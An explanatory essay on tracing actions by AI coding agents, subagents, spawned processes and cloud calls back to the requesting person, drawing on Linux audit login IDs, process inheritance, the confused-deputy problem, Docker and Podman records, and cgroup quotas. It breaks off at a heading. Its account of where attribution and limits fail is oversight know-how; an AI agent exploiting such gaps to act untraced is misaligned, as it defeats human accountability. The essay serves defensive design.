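# Tracing spawned processes, tool calls and delegated agents back to their originator

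## What it means to trace an action to its originator

Tracing an action to its originator means starting from something a computer did, such as deleting a file or running up a cloud bill, and working back to the person or organisation whose request triggered it. This takes few steps when people type their own commands. It takes more when someone hands a task to an AI agent, a system in which a language model chooses what to do next, because the agent can start programs, call outside services and pass parts of the job to other agents. The identity of the original requester can be lost at any of these steps.

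*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that long chains of hand-offs may end in an "accountability vacuum", since nobody can reasonably expect the person at the top to audit agents several hand-offs down. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) set the standard that someone should be able to trace every consequential agent action to a human, check that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that do all of this reliably from end to end.

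### The working parts

A process is a running program. On Linux, the operating system most servers use, the kernel (its core) gives each process a number and records the number of its parent, the process that created it. Each process also has user IDs, which tie it to an account on the machine. A new process starts with copies of its parent's user IDs, according to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*.

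That page's title uses "credentials" for the numbers the kernel attaches to a process. More commonly, a credential is a password, key, or access token that a program presents to prove that it may act, and that a service checks before acting on a request. The difference matters for tracing because the kernel itself guarantees a process's user ID, whereas anyone who can read a key stored in a file can use it from any machine.

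A language model by itself only produces text. The agent scaffold is the software around it that runs its tool calls, keeps its records and applies its limits. Usage of the term varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffolding (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) from the harness (the loop that calls the model and executes its tool calls), but notes that several well-known products call both together a harness. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is useful for tracing because it covers all the software where the records and limits are kept.

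A tool call is the model's structured request for an action, which the scaffold then carries out. According to a University of Vermont guide to Anthropic's coding agent, "The model does not touch your machine directly." Surapani and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include both reading a file and sending a payment. A subagent is a separate model session that another agent starts to do part of its task. Unlike an ordinary tool, it can choose its own tools and start further subagents.

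The oldest of these terms is "principal", meaning a person, organisation or program that can hold authority and answer for an action. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as the entity to which a system grants authorizations and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". Several individuals can share one principal, called a "protection group" in their glossary, so an investigator can correctly trace an action to a principal without identifying a person.

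The originator is the principal whose request started a chain of work. Delegation is one principal letting another act for it within some scope, and the delegation chain is the ordered list of hand-offs from the originator to the principal that performs the action. Surapani and colleagues count agents, subagents and even the services at the end of the chain as principals, but they treat the human at the top as the source of all legitimate authority.

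### Three questions about one log line

Which program acted? Under whose authority? Who is charged for it? One line in a log can make these look like a single question.

Red Hat's *Understanding Audit log files* takes such a line apart. Someone on a Linux machine ran `cat`, a program that prints files, on the settings file of the remote-login service. The audit system, which writes down events that an administrator has chosen to watch, produced a record with more than two dozen fields. These are the ones that bear on tracing:

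| Question | Fields | Values in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which program acted? | `exe`, `pid`, `ppid` | `/bin/cat`, process 3538, started by process 2686 |
| Under whose authority? | `uid`, `euid` | user 1000 |
| Who logged in at the start? | `auid` | user 1000 |
| Who is charged? | none | |

Every user field holds 1000, but the fields record different things. When the user switches accounts, the ordinary user ID changes to the new account, while `auid`, the audit user ID, keeps the identity from login, and every process in the session inherits it. The `auid` field is an early attempt to record an originator alongside the authority in use.

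The line does not cover payment. *credentials(7)* lists checking resource limits among the uses of a process's user IDs, so in practice the account that supplies the authority is usually charged for the resources used as well, whether or not anyone decided that it should be.

With agents, the answers drift further apart. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who requested a task, the actor that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may be four distinct entities. *SARC* (2026), a proposed governance framework for agents, therefore gives each action a record with separate entries. It begins with the chain

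$$\mathbf{P} = [p_0, p_1, \dots, p_k],$$

where $p_0$ is the originating principal and each later $p_i$ is the agent at depth $i$. Then come the agent that selected the action, the agent that issued the tool call, the tool, the constraints the system checked, and the authority in force. That authority is the intersection along the chain. If $A(p)$ is the set of things $p$ may do, the last agent may do only what lies in

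$$A(p_0) \cap A(p_1) \cap \dots \cap A(p_k).$$

Each hand-off to another agent may narrow authority but never widen it, a rule called attenuation. *SARC* explains why the chain needs its own entry in the record: "An agent acting on behalf of a user is not the user." Even this fuller record does not identify who pays.

### Knowing afterwards and preventing beforehand

The record shows that the attempt to read the settings file failed (`success=no`) with error code 13, which means "permission denied" on Linux. `cat` failed because the file's permissions let only the administrator account read it. The audit rule only recorded the attempt. If the administrator deleted the rule, `cat` would still fail, but there would be no such record. If the administrator instead kept the rule and let everyone read the file, `cat` would succeed and the audit system would record who read it.

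Attribution links an action or a use of resources to a principal, while constraint stops or caps an action before it happens. Each of the two cases above has one without the other, and both cases occur in agent systems.

A fixed key for a cloud service is a common way to constrain actions without attributing them. The service can refuse any request outside the key's permissions. However, Surapani and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised program holding the same key, because it checks only for possession of the key.

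Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that tracing without any means of intervening only lets people reconstruct harm after it has happened. That is fair, but reconstruction is very useful to anyone who has to repair the damage or contest the bill.

Attribution can also be partial. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes a case in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The log records B's call but not that A started the task, so an auditor can identify only the immediate executor. Nian and colleagues propose measuring attribution as the fraction of actions for which an auditor can recover the full chain, so a log could name an executor for every action and still score zero.

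Attribution and constraint are separable, but some constraints depend on attribution. A quota is a ceiling on how much of a resource a principal or group may use, and it can limit one person only if the system links each use to that person while the work is running. If the system makes that link a week later, it can still bill the person but can't enforce the quota.

### Alice's failing test

Suppose Alice, a programmer, asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. Everything except the cloud service runs on her laptop, and one scaffold process drives all the model sessions. The work passes through five hand-offs:

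1. Alice gives the task to the agent.
2. The agent starts a subagent to investigate.
3. The subagent runs a shell command, a line of text that tells the operating system to start a program.
4. The command starts a test program.
5. The test program calls a cloud service, using a stored credential.

**Hand-off 1.** Alice started the scaffold from her own account, so its process carries her user ID and can open anything she can, except what the scaffold's own rules forbid. The scaffold keeps her request in its transcript, but the kernel doesn't record the request, and its records don't distinguish files the agent opened from files Alice opened. This is impersonation in the technical sense of acting with another principal's credentials so that the records show only that principal. It need not involve deceit.

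**Hand-off 2.** The operating system may have no new process to record, because the subagent's model session can run inside an existing one. Any identity the subagent has comes from the scaffold. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, each subagent has its own ID and transcript, and its messages carry a field that identifies the tool call that launched it.

A subagent may inherit only some of the limits a user sets. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent by default inherits the main session's tools and permission settings, but normally starts without the conversation and works from a task message written by the main agent. If Alice said earlier in the conversation that nobody should touch the billing database, and the main agent leaves that out of the message, the subagent never receives the rule. It would have inherited the rule if Alice had put it in the permission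 settings. The subagent's usage is still charged to Alice, because its requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

In **hand-off 3**, the scaffold creates a process for the command. The kernel copies Alice's user ID onto the process and records the scaffold as its parent, but it has no field for the subagent. The transcript records the text of the command and which subagent requested it. The two records describe the same event at different levels, so someone has to match them. Request traces (records of one request across several programs) and provenance graphs (records of which processes, data and principals led to which results) are attempts at this kind of matching.

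Claude Code's sandbox applies from this point if Alice has switched it on. It restricts file and network access at the operating-system level, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* states that it covers shell commands and the processes they start. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files use the permission settings instead, so a file restriction set in either the sandbox or the permission settings does not necessarily apply in the other.

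At hand-off 4, the test program automatically inherits the same user ID and sandbox, but the scaffold's record becomes less detailed. The scaffold requested one command and received its output, so if that command started forty processes, the transcript may not mention any of them. *SARC*'s record, read literally, stops a step earlier, with the agent that issued the tool call and the tool it called.

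**Hand-off 5.** The test program and the cloud service run on different machines and are connected by a network message, so neither is the other's parent process, and Alice's user ID has no meaning on the service's machine. The service receives a credential instead, quite possibly one that nobody chose for this task. According to the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, when a program built with the AWS Rust toolkit doesn't specify a credential, the toolkit looks for one in a fixed order, first in environment variables (settings that a process normally passes to its children) and then in shared files. The PHP toolkit also searches automatically and stops at the first valid credential it finds.

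If the credential belongs to a test account that Alice's whole team shares, the cloud service applies that account's permissions, logs its name and bills it. Neither Alice nor the subagent appears unless the test program adds them to the request. The account may also have powers that Alice lacks, which could create a confused deputy, a program led into using its own authority for a requester who lacks it. Alice's one request has produced two charges, the model usage on her plan and the cloud usage on the team's account, and nothing so far connects them.

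### Inherited links and passed-along links

A link in the chain survives a hand-off only if the new piece of work inherits it automatically or someone passes it along.

The sandbox and the kernel's user IDs are inherited automatically at hand-offs 3 and 4. The shell command cannot change this, and neither the subagent nor the author of the test program had to remember to pass them on. But at hand-off 5, Alice's name carries over only if the sender puts it in the message and the receiver keeps it. Hand-off 2 involves both kinds of transfer, because the scaffold copies the permission settings, while the remark about the billing database depends on what the agent writes.

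Passing a link along works between machines, and the link can carry detail that no kernel field has room for, such as the purpose of a task. But the chain breaks if one program in the middle fails to pass the link on, and the receiver needs some reason to believe a name that the sender could have made up.

An inherited identity is harder to leave out by mistake, but it follows the ancestry of processes, which can differ from the path of a request. An administrator described this problem on the Linux audit mailing list in 2017. The administrator had logged in, switched to another account and started an application whose background processes served other people. When a second user opened files through the application, the audit records still showed the administrator's login identity.

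Grubb (2017), in *auid of a script started by a daemon process*, traced the wrong name in the record to how the application had started. On older Linux systems, the start-up script runs inside the administrator's session, so the background processes inherit and keep the administrator's login identity. Under systemd, the service manager on most current Linux systems, the administrator's command only sends a message and systemd creates the process itself, so the login identity is unset. The record then no longer names the administrator, but it still doesn't name the second user. Because that user's request also reached the application as a message, the application would have to pass the name along itself.

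## Identity passed from parent to child process, 1970s to 2000s

The inheritance that put the administrator's name on the second user's file accesses comes from Unix, the operating system that Linux imitates. In *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (1974), Ritchie and Thompson describe a system in which, after start-up, a new process can appear only when an existing one splits in two. Every process therefore has a parent, and following the parents upward should lead to whoever started the work.

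### Fork and exec

Unix starts a program in two steps. A process calls `fork` to create a near-copy of itself, and the copy calls `exec` (`execve` on Linux) to replace the program it is running with another. When Alice types a command, her shell, the program that reads command lines, forks a child that starts as a second shell with the same code and memory. The child then calls `exec` to run the command, while the original shell waits for it to finish.

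Alice's user ID enters this chain at login. In Ritchie and Thompson's system, a process called `init` creates one child for each terminal. When Alice logs in, that child checks her name and password, sets its own user ID to hers, and executes the shell. Each new process then inherits her ID, so later programs don't have to check her password.

According to Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the child is an exact duplicate of its parent apart from a list of exceptions. Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* has a similar list for `exec`, with a warning that people often wrongly describe the call as starting a new process. These are the attributes that matter most for tracing:

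| Attribute | In the child after `fork` | After `exec` |
|---|---|---|
| Process number | new | unchanged |
| Parent's number | number of the process that forked | unchanged |
| Real user and group IDs | copy of the parent's | unchanged |
| Effective user ID | copy of the parent's | unchanged, except for set-user-ID programs |
| Environment | copy, with the rest of memory | whatever list the caller supplies |
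| Open files | same files, same position in each | still open, unless marked for closing |
| Resource limits | copy of the parent's | unchanged |
| Processor time used | zero | unchanged |

The environment is the least controlled of these. A cloud key in Alice's environment will normally reach the scaffold, the shell command and the test program unless one of them removes it. The kernel does not record who put it there.

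Open files also give a child process authority. The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, so a child can use an open file it inherited even if it could not have opened that file itself.

A child process inherits its parent's resource limits, but the kernel does not add up the resources used by a process and its descendants. Each child's processor-time counter starts at zero. The limit on the number of processes covers everything running under the same real user ID, so a runaway test suite and Alice's own editor count toward the same limit.

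### Real and effective user IDs

Pure inheritance is too rigid for a shared machine, because some programs need files that the people running them must not access directly. Ritchie and Thompson give the example of a program that keeps an accounting file, which nobody should read or change except through that program. Their solution was to add a set-user-ID bit to the program file. When the bit is on, the system runs the program with the user ID of the program file's owner. Anyone could set the bit on their own programs without an administrator.

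The system also keeps the invoker's ID, so the process now has two user IDs. *credentials(7)* calls them the real user ID, which determines who owns the process, and the effective user ID, which determines its permissions. For file access, Linux uses a separate ID that normally matches the effective one. Linux also saves a copy of the effective ID, so a set-user-ID program can drop its extra authority and regain it later.

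*Access rights for suid programs* (Harris, 1983) explains that the effective ID determined a process's permissions and the owner of any file it created, while the real ID served mainly for the kernel's accounting. Suppose Alice runs a set-user-ID program that belongs to Bob. The kernel charges the processor time to Alice, but any file the program creates belongs to Bob. With only one ID, Bob would be charged every time somebody ran his program. This is an exception to the usual pattern, in which the account that supplies the authority is also charged. It makes attribution somewhat harder, since anyone who finds the file later sees only Bob's name on it.

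Charging for storage was harder. Ritchie and Thompson noted that if one user creates a file, a second links to it from another directory, and the first then deletes the original entry, the first user still owns a file that only the second wants. The simplest reasonably fair rule they could find was to split the charge equally among users with links to the file. They added that many installations avoided the issue by charging nothing.

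Set-user-ID also breaks attenuation, because the new program gains authority that its caller lacked. Linux can prevent this with an attribute called `no_new_privs`, which makes `exec` ignore the set-user-ID bit.

A privileged program is also at risk because it inherits an environment and open files that a less privileged caller chose. The best-known such program is `sudo`, which runs a command as another user, normally root, the administrator account. In 2024 OSnews reported on `run0`, a replacement from systemd's main developer, and gave this inherited context as one of the objections to `sudo`.

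### The compiler and the billing file

A program that runs with borrowed authority can become a confused deputy. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write any file in that directory. The company's billing file was also in SYSX. One user learned its name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

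Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could not refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, because some users might have legitimate access there. A check for the billing file's name would protect only that file, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote debugging output had been correct until somebody else granted the license.

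Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not indicate which one a given request was for. If $u$ is the user and $c$ the compiler with its license, the system in effect allowed every request that fell within

$$A(u) \cup A(c).$$

Applying attenuation would limit the compiler to the intersection, $A(u) \cap A(c)$. That would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics for any user who lacked access to the statistics file. The compiler needed $A(c)$ to write its statistics and $A(u)$ to write the user's output.

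Tymshare added a system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler choose one of its two authorities before opening a file. The request for the billing file would fail if the compiler had selected the invoker's authority. Unix programs that switch their effective user ID back and forth use much the same method. Hardy found that this approach didn't generalise, because some applications needed more than two authorities and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. The rule for when a program could open a file already had fourteen "and"s and "or"s by his last count.

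His preferred answer was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass. Each request carries its own authority, so the system never has to look up a file name and determine whose permissions apply.

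Unix can do a good part of this with open files. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* describe a launcher that opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. Ritchie and Thompson's shell already worked this way. When a user adds `>there` to a command, the shell's child opens the file `there` before it calls `exec`. A set-user-ID program gains its owner's authority only at `exec`, after the system has checked the file against the user's own permissions. If Tymshare's compiler had received its debugging file already open, the billing file would not have been overwritten.

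Hardy had a stake in capability systems as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind one called KeyKOS. His claim that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones rests on Key Logic's own experience. The claim that capabilities differ fundamentally from access lists has independent support from Rajani, Garg and Rezk, who proved it in a formal model of programs in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016).

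With capabilities, the programmer still has to make the compiler use the right one for each write. Capabilities also do little for attribution, because an open file can determine whether a write is allowed without recording who passed the file on.

### The audit login ID

The real user ID doesn't reliably identify the person either, because a program with enough privileges can change it. *Tracking Linux UIDs across process creation* (2016) uses `sudo` to show that the audit login ID, the `auid` field in the log line, stays the same even after a switch to root.

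Linux has exposed this number as a per-process file since 2005. The number grants no permissions, so a program doesn't need to change it to do its work. That is why it can stay the same after a change of account.

A user-space module, Linux-PAM's `pam_loginuid`, sets the login user ID at login. According to its manual page, *pam_loginuid(8)*, the module is only for "entry point applications", such as the login prompt, the remote-login service `sshd`, and the schedulers `crond` and `atd`. Administrators must leave it out of `sudo` and `su`, where it would replace the original login ID with that of the account the person had just switched to. Each login also gets a session number, the `ses` field, which child processes inherit. Grubb explained on the audit mailing list that investigators can use this number to tie an action to a particular login as well as to an account.

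Whether the login ID is permanent depends on how an administrator has configured the machine. At first, a process with a special audit privilege could change it at any time. Paris (2011), in a proposed kernel change titled *audit*, explained that this was necessary because `sshd` inherited the login ID of any administrator who restarted it by hand, and had to overwrite that ID whenever somebody else logged in. Under systemd the service starts with no login ID, so Paris could add an option that lets a process set the ID only while it is unset. Paris argued that an administrator who still started `sshd` by hand had become part of the chain of trust, and that the records should carry that administrator's ID.

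After the option appeared in version 3.3 of the kernel, people who started containers by hand could no longer log in inside them, because the container's `sshd` already had a login ID that it could not replace. (A container is a group of processes that run with their own isolated view of the system.) In a second message, Paris (2013, in *audit*) defended a change that would let a privileged process clear its own login ID. He quoted Grubb's objection that an unchangeable ID would stand up better in court, since nobody could argue that an action belonged to someone else. Paris answered that anyone with the audit privilege could turn auditing off, so calling the ID tamper-proof was "a lie".

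Paris was right about an ordinary machine. The guarantee Grubb wanted requires an administrator to lock the audit configuration as well as the login ID. STIG Viewer's *Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025) tells administrators to add the setting that makes login IDs immutable and counts its absence as a fault. An investigator who relies on `auid` should first check whether that setting was on.

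### Orphans, scheduled jobs and services

A process's parent ID identifies its creator only while the creator is alive. The Linux man page *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)* describes what happens when a parent exits before its child. The child's parent ID changes to that of its nearest living ancestor registered as a "subreaper", or to that of `init` if there is none.

Some background services orphan themselves on purpose, by forking twice and letting the process in the middle exit. A process can also be orphaned by accident. If the shell command in Alice's task starts a helper program and then finishes, the helper may become a child of systemd, and a list of running processes will no longer connect it to the command. The helper keeps Alice's login ID and session number, so an investigator can still trace it to her. To find out which command started it, the investigator needs a record made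 when the helper was created.

A scheduled job inherits no link to the session in which someone scheduled it. The scheduler `crond` is a system service with no login of its own, so the login module assigns each job a login ID based on the account it runs under. If Alice uses `sudo` to add a job to root's schedule, the records of that job will show root as the login ID. The login ID can also be missing at first. Red Hat's *What does "auid=4294967295" mean in the RHEL audit log?* includes an audit record of `crond` preparing a job for root with both the login ID and the session number unset, probably because the module had not yet run.

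Work that a service starts on request is harder to trace, because the requester is often logged in and identifiable but the work descends from a different process. Strode, in *util*, a change to the accountsservice program, explains that the program used to run commands under the requester's login ID, which gave a better audit trail. Strode removed the feature because many systems had made login IDs immutable. The kernel cannot tell whether a program is setting a correct login ID or a false one, so making the ID immutable blocks both.

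### Docker and Podman

Docker and Podman are programs for running containers, with almost the same commands. Walsh (2018), in *Podman*, used them to show how sending a request to a service affects the login ID. Podman uses `fork` and `exec` to create the container's process as its own descendant. The `docker` command instead sends a request to the Docker daemon, a background service, which has the container created. ADMIN Magazine's *Managing containers with Podman* adds that the daemon forwards the request to a second background service, containerd.

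Walsh, whose user ID was 3267, ran Podman and Docker with `sudo` and had each container print its login ID. The Podman container printed 3267, while the Docker container printed 4294967295, or $2^{32}-1$, which Linux uses for "unset". The Docker daemon descends from systemd, whose login ID is unset, and the container inherited that value.

Walsh then set the audit system to watch the machine's password file and modified the file from a privileged container of each kind. The two audit records included these fields:

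| Field | Started by Docker | Started by Podman |
|---|---|---|
| `auid` (login ID) | unset | dwalsh |
| `uid` and `euid` (real and effective IDs) | root | root |
| `ses` (session) | unset | 3 |
| `comm` (command) | touch | touch |

Both records show that a process running as root changed the file, but only Podman's links the change to Walsh. Walsh works for Red Hat, where Podman originated, but the result follows from the inheritance rules, and anyone with both programs can repeat it. In this example, `sudo` would normally have logged the `docker` command under Walsh's name, so he goes too far when he writes that an attacker who then deleted the Docker container would leave no trace on the system of who had changed the file. An investigator would still have to connect the `sudo` entry to the file change by other means, such as the time.

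Podman's advantage is also limited to identifying who started the container. If the container runs a service for other people, everything it does for them will carry the login ID of whoever started it, as in the case Grubb diagnosed in 2017. Because the container descends from the user's own process, it runs into the login problem that Paris described. A 2021 mailing-list message, *Current problematic cases with immutable loginuid*, still listed containers started inside a user's session among the things that an immutable login ID breaks.

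The alternative was to have Docker's daemon record who made each request. Ghosh (2015) asked for this in Red Hat's bug tracker, and Walsh replied that Docker 1.9 would log its users' actions. On a single machine, the daemon can look up which process is at the other end of a local connection and read that process's login ID, so it doesn't have to rely on the identity the requester claims.

Red Hat Bugzilla records an example from May 2016, on a test system running Red Hat's version. The daemon logged the removal of a container with the requester's process number, 2154, and the login ID 4294967295. Process 2154 was the kubelet, the service that manages containers on each machine for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines. One developer suspected that the logging patches had also stopped working properly. But even a correct lookup would have found only another background service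 with no login ID. Anyone who had asked Kubernetes to remove the container was at least one request further back.

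## Resource limits on groups of processes, from 1999

Shared services attribute both resource use and login IDs to the wrong party, for much the same reason. Unix charges resource use to processes, and a single background process may work for many people. Web servers made this a commercial problem in the 1990s, because the companies running them wanted to favour paying customers and stop any one client from using up the machine's resources.

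In *Resource containers* (1999), Banga, Druschel and Mogul argued that the process was the wrong unit for resource accounting. Operating systems used processes both to keep programs' memory separate and to allocate processor time and memory. Banga and colleagues kept the process for memory separation but moved resource allocation out of it, because the activity whose resource use someone wants to measure can be smaller or larger than a process.

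Early web servers forked a process for each connection, so each process corresponded to a client. Forking was slow, so later servers handled hundreds or thousands of connections in one process. The kernel then kept a single account of resource use for many clients. Servers often generated pages on demand by running a separate program through an interface called CGI, so that a fault in the program would not bring down the server. A request for such a page therefore used two processes.

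The kernel handles incoming network packets by interrupting whatever is running. Banga and colleagues found that most systems charged that time to the interrupted process, even if the packet was for another process, or did not charge it at all.

Attributing resource use to threads, the separate lines of execution within a process, would not have solved the problem, because a connection may need several threads in different processes and the same thread may switch among many connections.

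### Resource containers and the web server experiment

A resource container is a kernel object that represents one activity, such as serving one client's connection. The kernel charges each thread's work to the container the thread is currently bound to. A new thread starts with its creator's container, but the program can change the binding at any time, so a single-threaded server can switch containers when it switches clients. The server can also pass a container to another process, much as Unix processes pass open files. This lets the kernel charge a CGI program's processor time to the right client.

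Containers form a tree, and a parent's limit covers all its children. An administrator can therefore cap a whole web server without knowing how the server divides its share among clients.

Banga and colleagues built this into Digital UNIX and tested it on a 500 MHz workstation. With no competing work, their server answered 2,954 requests per second for a small file already in memory. They then added CGI requests that each used about two seconds of processor time. With four of these running at once on the unmodified system, the main server process got 40% of the processor, and the request rate for the small file fell to 44% of its maximum.

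More accurate accounting by process slowed the server further. The unmodified kernel had failed to charge the server for some of its network processing, which gave the server slightly more than an equal share. A version that charged this work to the right process removed that advantage.

With containers, the server placed all CGI requests under one parent container. Banga and colleagues capped that parent at 30% of the processor in one configuration and 10% in another. The requests stayed almost exactly within the cap, and the rate at which the server handled small files hardly changed as the number of CGI requests rose from one to five. Creating a new container for every request had no noticeable effect on throughput.

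This is good evidence that counting resource use by the right unit makes a limit effective, although it comes from one prototype and one server program. The design also relies on the server to switch containers correctly, since the kernel cannot determine which client a thread is serving. Banga and colleagues left out the rules for who may use which container, and a system whose users distrust each other would need them.

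### Linux control groups

Linux adopted part of this idea in control groups, or cgroups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes the current version. Every process belongs to exactly one cgroup, and the groups form a tree. A new process starts in the group its parent belongs to at that moment. Kernel components called controllers each manage one resource, such as memory or the number of processes. A limit set on a group also covers every group below it, and no setting lower in the tree can override it.

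Under the older Unix limits, Alice's editor and a runaway test suite share one allowance of processes. If the test suite has its own cgroup, it can reach its limit without preventing the editor from starting a process.

Cgroups also help with orphans, because a process keeps its cgroup when its parent exits. A helper left behind by one of Alice's commands still counts toward that command's group. An administrator can list everything in the group or kill the whole tree with one instruction, including processes that are forking at the time.

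A scaffold could use this for tracing by creating a cgroup for each command it runs. The kernel would then put all forty processes from Alice's test command in one group, even though the transcript mentions only the command. The scaffold would still have to record which group belonged to which subagent, because the kernel stores only the group's path. The research system AgentCgroup builds on cgroups to control the resources that AI agents' tool calls use.

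A process can move itself or another process to a different group, so Linux restricts who may do this. According to Heo, a process without root privileges needs write access to the membership files of the destination group and the nearest common ancestor, which is the lowest group that contains both the source and the destination.

Suppose an administrator gives a user control of two separate groups, C0 and C1, and the user creates subgroups inside each. The user may move a process between two subgroups of C0. A move from a subgroup of C1 to a subgroup of C0 fails, because the subgroups' common ancestor is above the groups the user controls. Without this restriction, the user could run work in whichever group had resources left.

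The check depends on file permissions, and everything in Alice's task runs under her user ID. If an administrator delegates a group to her, her test program can rearrange the subgroups inside it just as her scaffold can, unless a sandbox removes that access. The limit on the outer group still holds as long as the administrator does not give Alice write access to the files that set it.

Resource containers were proposed to handle both an activity spread over many processes and a single process that serves many clients. Cgroups can handle the first case but are much less suited to the second. By default, all threads in a process share a cgroup. Some controllers can treat threads separately, but the memory controller cannot.

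The first version of cgroups allowed threads to be in different groups more freely. Heo explains that the second version restricted this because information about what each thread is doing is usually available only inside the program, so an outside manager cannot sort the threads without the program's help. One scaffold process drives all of Alice's model sessions, so cgroups can separate the commands that her subagents run but not the memory that the subagents use inside the scaffold.

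### Copied, shared and subdivided quotas

Whether a limit set at the top still holds further down depends on how it passes to the children. For a parent with limit $L$ and $n$ children, the possibilities are:

| How the quota passes on | What each child may use | Most that parent and children may use together | Effect of one greedy child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | up to $L$ of its own | $(n+1)L$ | the other quotas stay the same |
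| Shared | whatever remains of $L$ | $L$ | the others may get nothing |
| Subdivided | an assigned part of $L$ | $L$ | it stops at its own part |

`fork` copies a parent's resource limits to its child. If a process with a 2 GiB memory limit starts ten children, each child gets its own 2 GiB limit, and the eleven processes can use 22 GiB in total without any of them exceeding its limit. A per-process limit therefore caps the whole task only if something also caps the number of processes.

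**Shared.** Everything in a cgroup draws on that group's limit, and subgroups can have lower limits of their own. Suppose a group has a memory limit of 8 GiB and two child groups with limits of 6 GiB each. The children's limits add up to 12 GiB, but the parent's limit also applies to their combined use:

$$u_1 + u_2 \le \min(8,\ 6+6) = 8\ \text{GiB}.$$

If one child group uses 6 GiB, the other can use only 2 GiB. Heo calls such limits over-committed, and Linux deliberately permits them. They use memory well when the two groups rarely need their maximum at the same time, but a 6 GiB limit doesn't guarantee 6 GiB. If the parent group reaches 8 GiB and the kernel cannot free any memory, the kernel may kill a process in a child group that is well below its own limit. Linux has separate settings for protecting a minimum amount of memory.

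Heo notes that memory use can temporarily exceed a hard limit in some circumstances, so the kernel is slightly less strict than the arithmetic. Kubernetes applies a shared limit on a larger scale by setting quotas for namespaces, which are named divisions of a cluster of machines.

In the **subdivided** method, the parent gives each child part of its own allowance. KeyKOS, the capability system behind Hardy's argument about confused deputies, did this well before 1999. It began at Tymshare and entered production use in 1983. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture*, by Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, one reason for building it was the need for more accurate accounting than any system then offered.

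In KeyKOS, the right to consume a resource is a capability like any other. The system manages disk storage through "space banks". The master bank holds a capability for every page of storage, and a bank can create subbanks. A department that has bought a megabyte receives access to a bank with 256 pages of 4 KB each. To use the processor, a process must hold a key to a "meter", which authorises it to run for a certain amount of time. The holder of the key can divide the meter into submeters.

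*Energy Management in Mobile Devices with the Cinder Operating System* (Roy, Rumble and colleagues, 2011) applies subdivision to a phone's battery. In Cinder, a "reserve" holds a right to use some quantity of energy. An application with 1,000 millijoules can split its reserve into one of 800 and one of 200, then let another thread draw only on the smaller one. The scheduler will not run a thread whose reserves are all empty. Roy and colleagues contrast this with ECOSystem, an earlier design in which child processes shared their parent's energy, so a web browser could not stop its plugins from using up the browser's allowance.

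Most programs need energy over time rather than all at once, so Cinder also has "taps", which move energy between reserves at a set rate. Roy and colleagues tested whether a process could gain energy by forking. They gave processes A and B about 68 milliwatts each, together enough to keep the phone's processor fully busy. B then started two children and gave each a tap that supplied a quarter of B's rate, or about 17 milliwatts.

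A continued to receive about half the processor's power, and B kept half of its original share. If the scheduler had divided the processor equally among the four processes, A's share would have fallen to a quarter. The shares for each process were Cinder's own estimates, but their sum closely matched the measured power draw.

Subdividing resources can waste them, because a child may not use its share. An idle plugin's reserve could fill with energy that no other program could use. Cinder therefore drains reserves back to the battery, by default removing half of an unused balance in ten minutes. Roy and colleagues had considered stricter rules against hoarding, but these would also have complicated non-malicious programs.

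### Memory and disk writes in the wrong account

All these calculations assume that the system attributes each use of a resource to the right group. Linux does this well for processor time because the kernel tracks which process is running, but memory is harder to attribute because it can stay allocated after the work that first needed it has ended.

Heo states that Linux charges memory to the cgroup that first caused its allocation, and keeps the charge there until the kernel releases the memory. Suppose Alice's agent runs two tests in separate cgroups, and both read the same 3 GiB file. Linux keeps the file's contents in memory after the first read, so the first test's group may be charged for the full 3 GiB while the second test uses the same copy without charge. Heo says it is indeterminate which group is charged for shared memory, although over time the charge tends to settle on a group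 with enough memory allowance.

Moving a process to another cgroup does not move its existing memory charges. If a scaffold starts a command and only then places it in a cgroup, some of the command's memory may remain charged to the group it started in. Heo advises assigning work to a group once, at the start.

Disk writes are harder to attribute because Linux usually delays them. A program changes a copy of the file in memory, and the kernel writes the change to disk later. The kernel tracks the memory page by page, but it assigns each file as a whole to one cgroup and counts the delayed writes against that cgroup. If another cgroup becomes the main writer for long enough, the kernel reassigns the file.

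This works when one group does most of the writing. If commands from several subagents write to one log file at the same time, the charges can be wrong. Heo warns that in such cases "a significant portion of IOs are likely to be attributed incorrectly". On file systems that don't support this tracking, the kernel charges delayed writes to the root cgroup instead of the group that made them.

Published research has also found that some kernel work done on behalf of a container can escape that container's account.

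### Charging the client of a shared service

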